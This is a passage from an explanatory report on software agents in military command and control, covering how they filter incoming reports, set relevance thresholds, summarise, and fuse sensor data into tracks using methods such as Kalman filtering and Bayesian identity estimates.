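# Software agents in military command and control: filtering, fusing, controlling access to information and tasking sensors

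## Command and control, and the part of it that agents take over

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces. Most people involved in it never give orders. They read and compare reports, keep maps up to date, decide which allies may see which documents, and request another look at places where something seems to have moved. Armed forces have begun to give parts of this work to software agents, which are programs that pursue an assigned goal by choosing their own steps. The agents do not fire weapons in this work, but they influence decisions that are formally the commander's, because the commander can only use the information that reaches headquarters.

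In *Understanding Command and Control*, Alberts and Hayes (2006) define command as setting the intent of an operation, the roles, the limits on action and the division of resources. Control checks whether the effort is on track and adjusts it within those limits, for example by sending a convoy by another road. Changing the purpose of the operation is a matter of command. Alberts and Hayes list information among the resources that command allocates, next to personnel and materiel, and note that the quality of the available information affects the ability to command at all. The NATO definition they reproduce includes acquiring, fusing and assessing information in command and control, alongside issuing plans and tasking forces. They consider such official definitions too political and too focused on legal authority to be useful for research, but this one helpfully treats information handling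 as part of command and control rather than a service to it.

### One report on its way to a commander

Suppose a drone films six trucks near a river at dusk, and its crew sends a short message with the time, the place and the words "possible bridging equipment". The message arrives at a headquarters whose staff is divided into sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and plans. An analyst on watch in the intelligence section reads it among 400 other messages during the shift, judges that it matters, shortens it and passes it on. This work is called filtering, and it consists of deciding which reports people see, in what order and in what summary.

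A second analyst, who works across all types of source, compares the message with a radar detection of eight moving objects from twenty minutes earlier. She concludes that six of the eight are the trucks and enters them as a single item on the common operating picture, the shared display of where friendly, hostile and unknown objects are believed to be. Combining reports in this way is called fusion, and the running record she has started for the trucks is called a track.

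An allied brigade holds the far bank. In an American headquarters, a foreign disclosure officer handles access control and has to decide whether the ally gets the image, only the location, or nothing. Meanwhile, a collection manager, who turns the staff's questions into requests for sensors, handles sensor tasking and asks the operations section to pull the drone off its planned route and keep it over the river. Titles and procedures differ between countries, but somebody has to do each of these jobs.

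The commander is then told in one sentence that a bridging company is probably at the crossing. Each of the four people who contributed to that sentence also left something out. About 390 messages stopped at the watch desk, two radar detections remain unexplained, the ally may lack the image, and no drone is watching the road that this one was meant to fly along.

### What counts as an agent

An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, such as which source to query or which sensor to task, without a person ordering each one. People often use the word more loosely. A June 2026 Defense One news report, *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, includes a scheduled search among its examples of an agent's work. The narrower definition excludes a search that runs every hour on the same words, because it chooses nothing. The boundary is not sharp, and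 *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree. It looks for a system that runs without direct intervention, reacts to changes around it, takes the initiative towards an objective, and communicates with people and other programs.

Software that uses fixed rules chooses its next step by following branches that its designers wrote. A rule might mark as urgent any report of bridging equipment within 30 kilometres of a friendly unit. The rule works the same way every time, but it misses a report in which the crew wrote "pontoons". An officer can read the rule to find out why.

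Trained software gets its behaviour from data, and optimising software gets it from a score. A classifier that has learned from thousands of past reports which ones analysts opened would probably catch the pontoons. A scheduler that assigns drones to areas searches for the assignment with the highest value under a given formula. People choose the training data and the formula but not the individual result, which comes from a set of numbers that an officer cannot simply read.

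In an LLM agent, the planning is done by a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. The model calls tools such as databases and sensor interfaces, keeps a memory and works in a loop. If its goal is to find out whether the bridging company will cross tonight, the agent might search the message archive, find the radar detection, query the radar database about the two unexplained objects, get no answer, turn to last week's satellite images instead, and write a summary. Nobody specified that sequence in advance, and the agent may take a different path if given the same goal again. Richard and colleagues point out that such variation accumulates, because the output of each step becomes the input of the next.

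There is some dispute about how hard a problem such a planner can handle. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model performs only a limited number of operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it cannot reliably complete a task that needs more computation than its tokens allow. Defense One cites his argument as a reason for caution about military agents. The argument seems strongest against a model that answers in one go. An agent that runs in a loop can use more tokens and hand calculations to ordinary software, though it still has to pick the right tool and give it the right input.

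Defence research on agents long predates language models. Richard and colleagues take their four features from a 1995 definition by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. Around the turn of the century DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a programme called Control of Agent-Based Systems. In the related Coalition Agents Experiment, which ended in 2002, researchers from the United States, Britain and other countries used agents to connect their separate command software for a fictional peace operation in Africa. Engineers had to agree the message formats and much of the vocabulary in advance. In several of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, the agents instead pass each other summaries in ordinary language. This saves much of the integration work, but it also removes the check that a fixed format provides, such as a field that accepts only a grid reference and would reject "somewhere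 near the river".

Another line of work, on trained software, included the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017 by recognising objects in drone video. LLM agents are more recent, and in mid-2025 *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a survey for a Defense Department information centre, still described agentic AI as an emerging capability.

### Four stages and three dimensions

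*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A warning system, for example, might gather and analyse data without human help but leave the decision and the action to its crew. The model starts from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of their work.

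In this scheme, sensor tasking and most filtering belong to information acquisition, and fusion belongs to analysis. Access control fits less neatly because it determines who can acquire what. An official can therefore say with some justification that these agents work in the early stages and that the commander still chooses the action. But all four stages recur within each task. A sensor-tasking agent gathers requests, weighs them, selects a drone and sends it. This is acquisition for the commander, but for the collection manager, the agent has made a decision and carried it out.

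The four stages also say little about the organisation around the operator, and for that the framework of Alberts and Hayes is more useful. They describe any approach to C2 by three dimensions:

- the allocation of decision rights (who is entitled to decide what);
- the patterns of interaction (who deals with whom, and how);
- the distribution of information (who knows what).

As Alberts and Hayes define it, a decision right belongs to whoever others accept as the authoritative source on a particular choice under particular circumstances. That acceptance can rest on law or regulation, but also on practice, role, merit or force of personality. They therefore want to know how an organisation actually works, which may differ from its doctrine.

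They regard the dimensions as interdependent. The allocation of decision rights shapes the patterns of interaction, and together these largely determine who knows what. Influence also runs the other way. When a unit is ambushed, its commander reacts without waiting for permission and informs higher headquarters afterwards. If that reaction goes beyond the existing plan, the distribution of decision rights has changed during the operation. *C2 by Design*, by Conley, Freeman and colleagues, later used the same three variables as a practical aid for designing operations that involve organisations outside the commander's authority.

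### Why choosing a source is already a decision

Richard and colleagues argue that agents shift all three dimensions at once, often without anyone in the organisation having decided to change them. When agents delegate work to one another, they create new patterns of interaction by taking over exchanges that staff officers used to handle. An agent with a lasting memory changes the distribution of information, because an officer coming on watch inherits context that would once have left with the previous shift. An agent that seeks out information on its own acquires decision rights, because its choice of sources determines what the commander has to reason with.

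The last of these claims is the least obvious, so consider an invented case. A commander must place the only reserve battalion along a river with a northern and a southern crossing. There are three sources for each crossing, but the agent preparing the briefing has time to query only three in total. It picks the three northern ones because they responded fastest last week, and they show bridging equipment. The briefing reads: "Bridging equipment at northern crossing. No reports of activity in the south." Both statements are true, and the commander sends the reserve north. If the agent had queried even one southern source, the commander might have learned of bridging equipment there too and kept the battalion between the two crossings.

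Of the twenty ways to pick three sources out of six, nineteen include at least one southern source, and the agent picked the one that includes none. Alberts and Hayes define a decision as a choice among alternatives, even when the decision-maker is unaware of the choice. If the staff works from the agent's selection every evening without reviewing it, their acceptance gives the agent the decision right over where the headquarters looks.

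Analysts have always chosen which files to open, but their role gives them that right, the rest of the staff knows it, and the commander can ask them whether the south was quiet or nobody checked. An agent can also report which sources it queried, if its developers built it to do so and someone reads the record.

One can also fairly object that a program cannot hold a right. Alberts and Hayes speak only of individuals and organisations, and on a strict reading the right in the river case belongs to whoever configured the agent or answers for it. This seems correct, but that person may not know they hold it. Whoever writes a fixed rule at least settles the order of the sources in advance, and others can read the rule, whereas an LLM agent settles the order while it runs. Richard and colleagues reason from the properties of agents and ran no experiment in a headquarters, so it remains unknown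 how often this would change a real commander's decision.

### What is in service and what is announced

The largest system of this family in documented use is the Maven Smart System, a software platform owned by the US government and built by the company Palantir. It brings intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps together for commanders and analysts (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). An agreement of 1 October 2026 opened it to every Marine Corps command, and the Marines have replaced their manual procedure for situation reports with a Maven application. A senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 in September, after the start of the war with Iran (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says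 the platform has spread beyond intelligence and targeting to logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). These are officials' own figures, and the number of users does not show how much a staff relies on what the platform shows.

Maven is a platform on which agents can run, rather than an agent itself. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, from November 2026, Captain Ryan Hetrick describes a task force that meets with units and builds agents for them on Maven and on GenAI.mil, the department's portal to commercial AI models. One of these agents helps produce spot reports, which are short first accounts of an event, so it works close to the point where filtering begins. Army Cyber Command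 also uses agents with a human in the loop, meaning that a person checks their work before it takes effect. Its commander confirmed this in October, in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). However, those agents operate on computer networks and do not maintain a picture of a battlefield.

A strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 is driving these efforts. In it, the Department of War (2026), the US administration's current name for the Department of Defense, set up seven "pace-setting projects" and required a first demonstration of each within six months. The Secretary of War wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He gave every component thirty days to hand over a catalogue of its data holdings, and required anyone who refuses a data request from the chief digital and AI office to justify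 the refusal within seven days. This is a considerable change for access control, because it puts the burden of argument on the official who wants to withhold data.

Of the seven projects, Agent Network comes closest to the work of the staff at the river. The department unveiled it on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk, two weeks before the six months ran out. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America take part.

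Officials state in the same release that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. In the January memorandum, the project covered work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Both descriptions can be true if agents assist along the whole chain and people make the choices. But presenting options is already partly in the stage of selecting a decision, because a commander who receives three options will mostly choose among those three. The department promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but the release contains no results from either. A Defense Department official from outside the project told Defense One that many offices are now deploying agents and that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

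NATO's communications agency bought a version of Maven for the alliance's operational command in March 2025, so European and American headquarters now have closely related software. The British government promised in its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 to build a "digital targeting web" linking sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027, and the British Army tested a system of this kind, Asgard, during an exercise in Estonia in 2025. China is harder to assess from outside. Its military writers expect an "intelligentised" form of war, and the Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power describes a concept in which a network using big data and AI would find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct strikes at them. The report is a rival's reading of Chinese doctrine, and it does not establish which of these tasks, if any, a Chinese headquarters has handed to agents.

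## Filtering: deciding which reports reach people

The analyst on watch at the river headquarters had 400 messages in a shift and could at least glance at every one. A larger headquarters also takes in sensor alerts, intercepted communications, press reports and messages from subordinate units. If these total 100,000 reports a day, no staff can read them all, so a filtering agent reads them and passes on a small share. The agent needs a statement of what the commander has to know, a way to score each report against it, and a threshold below which reports stay hidden. It then ranks the rest, summarises them and routes them to someone. Human staffs do the same, mostly by habit, but whoever sets up an agent has to make a choice at each step.

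### The commander's questions and the score

American headquarters list what a commander needs to know as "critical information requirements". *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a guide from the Pentagon's joint training staff (Joint Staff J7), divides them into questions about the adversary and environment, and those about friendly forces. At the river, the staff might ask whether the enemy can bridge it within 48 hours and whether the reserve battalion can move at night.

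The questions an agent uses to filter reports can be worded narrowly or broadly. A narrow question, such as "Any bridging equipment within 30 kilometres of the river", is easy to score and to test. A broad one, such as "Any sign that the enemy is preparing to attack", also covers preparations that nobody foresaw, but it leaves much more to the agent's interpretation. Joint Staff J7 favour breadth at higher headquarters, where commanders often found requirements tied to particular foreseen events too narrow. They also advise staffs to write the requirements during planning and review them as the mission changes. An outdated requirement probably does more damage with an agent than with an experienced analyst, who would pass on news of a landing downstream even if no question covered it.

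Designers can score reports with fixed rules or a classifier trained on past reports. In *Mission Profiles and Evidential Reasoning for Estimating Information Relevancy*, Denny and Walenz (2010) argue that rules handle doubtful sources and uncertain information poorly, while learned filters can fit one context too closely and have no explicit connection to the mission's goals. In their design, the operator draws that connection as a graph. For example, the goal of keeping a patrol drone safe has subgoals such as avoiding bad weather and shoulder-fired missiles. The operator attaches events to the subgoals, names the agents that report those events, and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1.

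The calculation treats uncertainty separately from disbelief, so weak trust in a source moves the result towards "unknown" rather than "no". Suppose an agent reports a collision course with belief 0.7, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2, and the operator's trust in that agent is 0.8, with the remaining 0.2 uncertain. Multiplying by the trust gives belief 0.56 and disbelief 0.08, and the other 0.36 is uncertainty. Someone has to draw the graph, though, and redraw it when the plan changes. An LLM agent can score a report directly against a question in ordinary language, but without weights like these for an officer to inspect.

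### Setting the threshold

Let p be the probability that a report matters. If the agent shows it and it does not matter, the reader suffers a needless interruption, with cost C_false. The expected cost of showing the report is therefore (1 − p) × C_false. If the agent withholds it and it does matter, the cost is C_miss, so the expected cost of withholding is p × C_miss. Showing is the better choice when

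(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

and solving this for p gives the threshold rule:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The rule is a special case of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, which Elkan (2001) worked out for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If missing a report is 99 times as bad as a needless interruption, the threshold is 1%, and the staff should see even reports that are 98% likely to be useless. If an interruption is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 80%, as in an example in *Classifier Calibration* (2021). The losses can also differ from report to report, which gives each report its own threshold. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) covers this case. A report of a possible river crossing might justify a threshold of 0.1%, and one of a broken-down truck a threshold of 20%.

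The rule only works if the scores are real probabilities, so that about one in a hundred of the reports scored at 1% matters. Many classifiers rank reports in roughly the right order but give misleading scores. A common reason is that the proportion of important reports in the training data differs from the proportion in service. Suppose developers train a filter on equal numbers of important and unimportant reports, and it gives a new report a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 50 reports in 100,000 matter in service, the correct odds are 9 to 1,999, which is a probability of about 0.45%. With a threshold of 1%, the agent should withhold the report despite its high score. Elkan gives a general formula for this correction, which assumes that important and unimportant reports each look the same in service as they did in training.

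A more basic difficulty is comparing the harms from different errors. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use the example of a missile warning system. A false alarm disrupts a base's normal work, while a missed attack kills people and destroys equipment, and these harms have no common unit. The researchers propose starting from how much an analyst has time to review. In their invented example, an imagery analyst receives 10,000 images a day, of which ten are useful, and can review 100. Picking at random, the analyst finds one useful image every ten days. A filter that catches 62% of the useful images and correctly rejects 98% of the others raises this to three a day. A second filter has higher overall accuracy, 99% against 98%, but it catches only 10% of the useful images, so the analyst finds one a day.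 Under fairly mild assumptions, the best setting for a filter returns exactly as many items as the analyst can review.

This is a practical way to start, but it still involves a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a wasted look. If the last image to make the list has a 3% chance of being useful, the office is treating a miss as about 32 times as bad. Someone should at least work out that figure and ask the commander whether it sounds right.

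### What rarity does to a good filter

Of the 100,000 reports a day, assume that 50 matter. The table compares two filters, with reading time at two minutes per report.

| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Important reports caught | 95% | 80% |
| Unimportant reports wrongly passed | 1% | 0.1% |
| Reports shown per day | about 1,047 | about 140 |
| Share of these that matter | 4.5% | 29% |
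| Important reports lost per day | 2.5 | 10 |
| Reading time per day | 35 hours | under 5 hours |

More than 95% of the reports the looser filter shows are false alarms, even though it wrongly passes only 1% of unimportant reports. Unimportant reports outnumber important ones by about 2,000 to 1, so that 1% amounts to 1,000 false alarms, against 47 or 48 important reports. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a filter that showed nothing would score 99.95%, higher than both the looser filter (99.0%) and the stricter one (99.9%).

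The looser filter saves 7.5 important reports a day but adds about 900 needless readings, or 120 for each report saved. By the threshold rule, it is the better choice if missing an important report does more than 120 times as much harm as an interruption. That assumes the staff has 35 staff-hours a day for reading. If it has only five, people will skim or stop early, and which reports they miss will depend on who is tired and when.

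### Ranking and routing

Ranking reports helps when a reader stops early, because the reader has already seen the top of the list. An agent can rank by the probability that a report matters, which the staff can check against later events. It can also multiply that probability by the harm that missing the report would cause, which puts a 5% chance of a tank brigade at the river above a 60% chance of a broken-down supply truck. This second order seems better for a commander, although someone has to estimate the harm.

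Readers also differ in how much they want to see. *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) describes a system that produced forecasts from open sources for analysts in several branches of the US government. Some analysts wanted as many alerts as possible and sorted them by their own methods. Others were studying one region, such as Venezuela, and wanted a few reliable alerts. The developers attached an expected quality score to each forecast so that analysts could set their own cut-off. In a headquarters, however, two officers with different cut-offs may arrive at the same briefing having read different forecasts.

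Joint Staff J7 advises staffs to specify who must learn of an event, how soon, and whether an email is enough or a phone call is required. One headquarters it observed gave the top priority, FLASH, to the death of a coalition soldier, and the next, IMMEDIATE, to the loss of communications with a command post for more than two hours. J7 advises keeping these "wake-up criteria" separate from the commander's critical requirements, because a stream of tactical news draws a senior commander into decisions that lower levels of command should make. An agent that routes each report to one named person makes responsibility clear, but the report may go unread if that person is asleep. If the agent copies in ten people, each may assume that another has dealt with the matter.

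### What summaries lose

Most readers will read only the summary of a report. An agent can shorten the original by cutting words and sentences, or it can write a new text. Cutting keeps the source's vocabulary and makes invented details less likely, while a new text reads better and can merge several reports. Both methods can change the meaning. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses ten categories of error for summaries of financial texts, including invented details, flipped negations, facts attached to the wrong party, and dropped qualifiers that turn a tentative claim into a definite one. Deleting "possible" from the drone crew's "possible bridging equipment" would be an error of the last kind.

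Omission is probably the larger problem. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital records, reports that evaluations now find it to be the most common failure in summaries by language models. It is also easy to overlook in testing, because a check that every sentence has support in the source will pass a summary that leaves out the main fact. In *LLM-ReSum* (2026), annotators judged 180 patent summaries from six models, and some contained nothing false but left out key claims. Those models were old, up to GPT-3.5-turbo, but the same check would also miss omissions in a newer model's summaries.

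Newer models come close to human experts on some texts. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists scored summaries out of ten, and the scores for an expert and for Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, did not differ significantly. The expert averaged 9.14 for correctness and 8.86 for completeness, while Sonnet averaged 9.12 and 8.40. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), however, human summaries were still more informative and more faithful than the models' across several domains. The models' errors were especially common in claims that required reasoning or synthesis beyond the source, which an agent also needs when it condenses twelve fragmentary messages into one sentence.

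Scores out of ten do not show how many summaries lose a caveat, and military messages are terser than medical literature. Suppose, for illustration, that one summary in fifty loses a caveat. About 21 of the 1,047 reports that the looser filter passes each day would then reach readers with false certainty, and about one of those would be a report that matters.

Software can also search for omissions. Lin and colleagues trained a detector on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models came into wide use, so that it learned which facts doctors think worth including. Run on 5,000 hospital admissions, the detector took 18 to 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary. At that rate, checking 1,047 summaries a day would cost only 31 to 136 dollars. The delay may be less acceptable, since the Department of War promises commanders options "within seconds". A headquarters would also need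 an archive of good human summaries to train the detector, which would learn to overlook whatever the analysts who wrote them habitually left out.

### An experiment with German soldiers

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at the German armed forces' university in Munich that tested whether such tools help military readers. They recruited 30 people, mostly from a master's programme in intelligence, and analysed the results of 29, all serving soldiers. Each had 30 minutes to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, using 50 news articles. About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were distractions, but all 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". Fourteen soldiers had an AI tool that answered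 questions with references, summarised articles and marked names and places. The other 15 had a keyword search and saw the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary.

The soldiers with the tool averaged 18.2 points and the others 11.5, measured against the answers of seven experienced analysts who had no time limit. Their estimates of the likelihood of various claims were also closer to the analysts'. Most of the gain came from questions with short factual answers. On three of the seven blocks of questions, including those that called for longer arguments, the difference was not statistically significant.

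Two trick questions are more relevant to filtering than the averages. One was which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the right answer was "none". The tool's search got both wrong because, as Nitzl and colleagues explain, the model always finds some passage that could pass for an answer. For a watch officer, "nothing to report" is often the correct answer, and a filter that cannot give it will raise false alarms on quiet nights. The team also found that when the model summarised in its own words, it added knowledge from its training data. The tool therefore shortens texts mainly by leaving out parts of sentences, which reduces invention but may make it more likely that words like "possible" are lost.

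The experiment used small groups and only one scenario, and its design cannot separate the effect of the summaries from that of the search. It shows that the tool helps people find information in a small collection under time pressure. Because the soldiers could open any of the 50 articles themselves, the experiment does not measure what happens when an agent withholds 99% of a much larger collection.

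### Why lost reports are hard to see

A useful report that the filter discards is harder to notice than a false alarm, because staff read the false alarm and find it useless but don't see the discarded report. If the enemy makes a surprise river crossing, for example, staff may conclude that no sensor detected the preparations, even if the filter had discarded a report of them.

Users' confidence in an agent is no substitute for measuring its performance. In *SmartBook* (2023), ten intelligence analysts and two Canadian government decision-makers tried a system that drafts situation reports. At first they examined its sources and claims closely, and their trust then grew much as it would in a human analyst. Even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, such checking would mostly catch invented claims, because a reader can follow a reference and find that it does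 not support the claim. Readers are less likely to notice that the agent dropped a report, because the output contains no reference to it.

The obvious remedy is to read a random sample of the discarded reports. Suppose the staff reads 3,000 and none of them matters. If a share q of the discarded reports were important, the chance of finding none would be (1 − q) to the power of 3,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%. It is very nearly 3/n for a sample of n reports, or 0.1% here. The looser filter discards about 98,950 reports a day, so the staff still cannot rule out losing about 99 important reports a day.

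Only 50 important reports arrive each day in this example, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Even if the filter had thrown away all 50, a sample of 3,000 would miss every one of them about 22% of the time. If people sampled 3,000 reports a day for a month and found no important ones among the 90,000, the bound would fall to about 3.3 losses a day. At two minutes per report, this would take 100 hours of reading every day, and the result would hold only if neither the filter nor the enemy's behaviour changed during the month.

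The staff learn more from planting 100 test reports than from checking thousands of discarded ones, because every planted report is one the agent should show. They write realistic reports, mix them into the incoming traffic and count how many the agent shows. If it shows all 100, the same 3/n bound puts the miss rate below 3%, or fewer than 1.5 of the 50 important reports a day. If it shows 95, it probably catches between 89% and 98% of important reports and misses roughly one to six a day.

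Planted test reports only test for losses that staff thought of. The RAND report gives the example of a system that recognises tanks in images and then encounters a new model that the adversary has just fielded. Similarly, if staff write "bridging equipment" in all 100 test reports, they won't discover from them that the filter drops reports of "pontoons". Real reports that proved important in past operations, with names and dates changed, would probably be better test material than invented ones. Staff also need a reliable way to remove the test reports before anyone acts on them, using a marking that the filter can't read. Random sampling is still worthwhile alongside planted reports because it can reveal losses that nobody imagined.

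### Filters that learn from clicks

Developers can also let a filter keep learning from which reports its users open. This saves the staff from labelling reports, and the filter adapts to a new operation without anyone rewriting its rules. But users may open a report out of curiosity even if it is not valuable, and the filter gets no clicks on reports it does not show.

Suppose the staff opens 30% of the reports about the river and 10% of those about a supply road in the rear, and the agent shows only topics with a predicted opening rate above 15%. The agent stops showing reports about the road. A month later, saboteurs begin to mine it. The staff would now open 80% of the reports about the road, but they never see them, so the prediction stays at 10%. If the same clicks also influence where drones fly, the drones will visit the road less often and there will soon be fewer reports about it.

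Such a filter is also harder to test. The RAND researchers note that each round of training changes its performance, so last month's result may no longer apply. More training may even make the filter worse, since some systems improve, then get worse, then improve again. The staff can repeat the test after every round, but with many tests some results will look good or bad by chance.

One partial remedy is to show readers a few discarded reports at random. Showing 0.1% of them would add about 99 readings a day to the looser filter's 1,047. But if the road produces 500 reports a day, readers would see only one every two days, and the filter would take weeks to learn from so few. Reserving a few places in the list for each of the commander's stated questions works faster, but only if one of those questions is about the road.

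## Fusion: combining sensor reports into one picture

The reports that pass a filter often concern the same few objects. The analyst at the river had to decide which of the eight objects on the radar were the drone crew's six trucks, and a fusion agent makes this kind of decision for every report. It converts the reports to a common time and coordinate system and works out which of them concern the same object. Then it updates its estimate of where the object is and what it is, and infers what the people controlling it intend. Mistakes carry over to later steps, so matching a report to the wrong truck distorts the agent's estimates of that truck's position, identity and purpose.

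### The levels of the JDL model

Engineers usually organize this work using the JDL data fusion model. A subgroup of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), made up of experts and US officials, devised it in the late 1980s. Alan Steinberg, Christopher Bowman and colleagues, who played a large part in revising the model, wrote a history of it, published by the International Society of Information Fusion (ISIF, 2024). They define fusion as combining data to estimate the states of entities, and they sort the model's levels by what is being estimated.

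| Level | What is estimated | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patterns in a signal | Which radar echoes are vehicles and which are noise |
| 1 | The state of one object | Where a truck is, how fast it moves, what type it is |
| 2 | Relations between objects | Six trucks form one bridging company |
| 3 | Courses of action and their outcomes | The company will try to bridge the river tonight |
| 4 | The state of the fusion system itself | The radar's clock runs ten seconds slow |

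Alignment draws on levels 0 and 4. Matching reports and updating position and identity belong to level 1, and assessing intent belongs to levels 2 and 3. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues warn against treating the levels as a fixed sequence, because knowledge of the situation also helps to identify single objects. Analysts who expect a crossing will more readily identify a blurred truck as a bridging truck. That is a sensible use of context unless they expect the crossing because of the same blurred truck, in which case their confidence rises without any new evidence.

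### Aligning and matching reports

In the twenty minutes between the radar detection and the drone's film, a convoy driving at 30 km/h would have covered 10 km. The agent has to project the radar position forward to the time of the film before it can compare the two reports. If the speed is uncertain by 3 km/h, the predicted position is uncertain by 1 km, so an old report is much less useful even if the radar was precise. Clock errors matter more for fast objects. An aircraft at 380 knots covers almost 200 metres a second, so a ten-second error in a sensor's clock results in a position error of about 2 km.

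Suppose the radar picks up the trucks again and places them 2,000 metres from the crossing, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 300 metres. The drone places them at 1,600 metres, with a typical error of 100 metres. The agent divides the gap by the error it would expect in that gap:

400 / √(300² + 100²) ≈ 1.3.

A gap of 1.3 standard deviations is not unusual, so the two reports may well be about the same trucks. A gap of 1,200 metres would be 3.8 standard deviations, and software with a limit of three would open a second track.

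A generous limit merges separate objects, while a strict one splits a single object in two when it brakes or turns. The staff can often see a split because two symbols move side by side on the map. A false merger is harder to notice because one object disappears from the picture, although the remaining track may zigzag between the reported positions of the two objects.

When objects are close together, the agent can assign each report to the best match or spread it over several candidates according to their probability. Spreading avoids relying on a single match, but neighbouring tracks can then drift together. Because of this problem, the developers of ARTAS replaced their first matching method with one that keeps neighbouring tracks apart, according to Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom in the ISIF collection. ARTAS fuses radar reports for air traffic control in 43 member states of Eurocontrol.

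### Updating position, identity and intent

To merge two position estimates, the standard formula weights each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its typical error:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

The drone's error is a third of the radar's, so its estimate gets nine times the weight. The merged position is 1,640 metres from the crossing, with a typical error of 95 metres, slightly less than the drone's alone. The formula assumes the two errors are independent.

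A Kalman filter repeats this calculation for each new measurement. It predicts where the object should be and merges the prediction with the measurement. Its designers must decide how much movement to expect. A filter set for steady motion lags behind a vehicle that turns, while one set for sharp turns follows errors in the measurements. The method behind ARTAS runs several filters side by side, for steady flight, changes of speed and turns in either direction, and weights them by how probable each kind of motion currently is.

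For identity, the agent can use Bayes' rule in odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is if the object is hostile than if it is not. Suppose 10% of the vehicles on a road are hostile, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A scout reports a vehicle without the recognition panels that friendly crews use, and this report is four times as likely if the vehicle is hostile as if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds by four gives 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. That justifies a second look, but the vehicle is still probably not hostile.

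Estimates of intent have the weakest support because no sensor measures intent. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* places threat assessment at level 3, together with the assessment of courses of action. Six bridging trucks beside a river are consistent with a planned crossing, an exercise or a deception. An air traffic tracker can check its position estimates against millions of later measurements, but no headquarters has a record of thousands of river crossings to check its estimates of intent against. An estimate of "70% likely to cross" therefore deserves less trust than a 70% estimate of a vehicle's type, even if the display shows them the same way.

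### One report by three routes

The scout's report may reach the headquarters by radio, again in the allied brigade's evening summary, and a third time in a bulletin from higher headquarters. An agent that treats these as three independent reports multiplies the odds that the vehicle is hostile by four each time. The odds rise from 1:9 to 64:9, and the probability from 10% to 88%, though nobody has looked at the vehicle a second time. Repetition also makes position estimates look too precise. Counting one drone estimate three times shrinks its stated error from 100 metres to 58, so a patrol sent to find the trucks will search too small an area.

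Rewording makes the copies hard to recognise. The radio message might say "no panels", the brigade's summary "unmarked vehicle" and the bulletin "suspected hostile vehicle". By the time of the bulletin, someone has also turned an observation into a conclusion. If language models rewrite reports at every stage, reworded copies will probably become more common.

One remedy is to give each report a provenance tag that identifies the original observation and stays with every copy and summary, so that the agent counts each observation once. When units exchange tracks instead of reports, the agent can subtract what a partner's estimate already contained at the last exchange and add only what is new. In the ISIF collection, Chong, Govaers and Koch explain that this approach aims to recover the estimate that a single centre with all the measurements would have reached, so in the ideal case it loses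 no precision.

Every system along the route has to preserve the tags, which takes bandwidth and a common format, and an ally may remove them to protect a source. Discarding reports that share an identifier can also lose information. If two analysts watch the same video and only the second notices fresh tyre tracks, her report would be discarded as a duplicate even though it adds information.

When nobody knows how far two estimates overlap, the agent can use covariance intersection:

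P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

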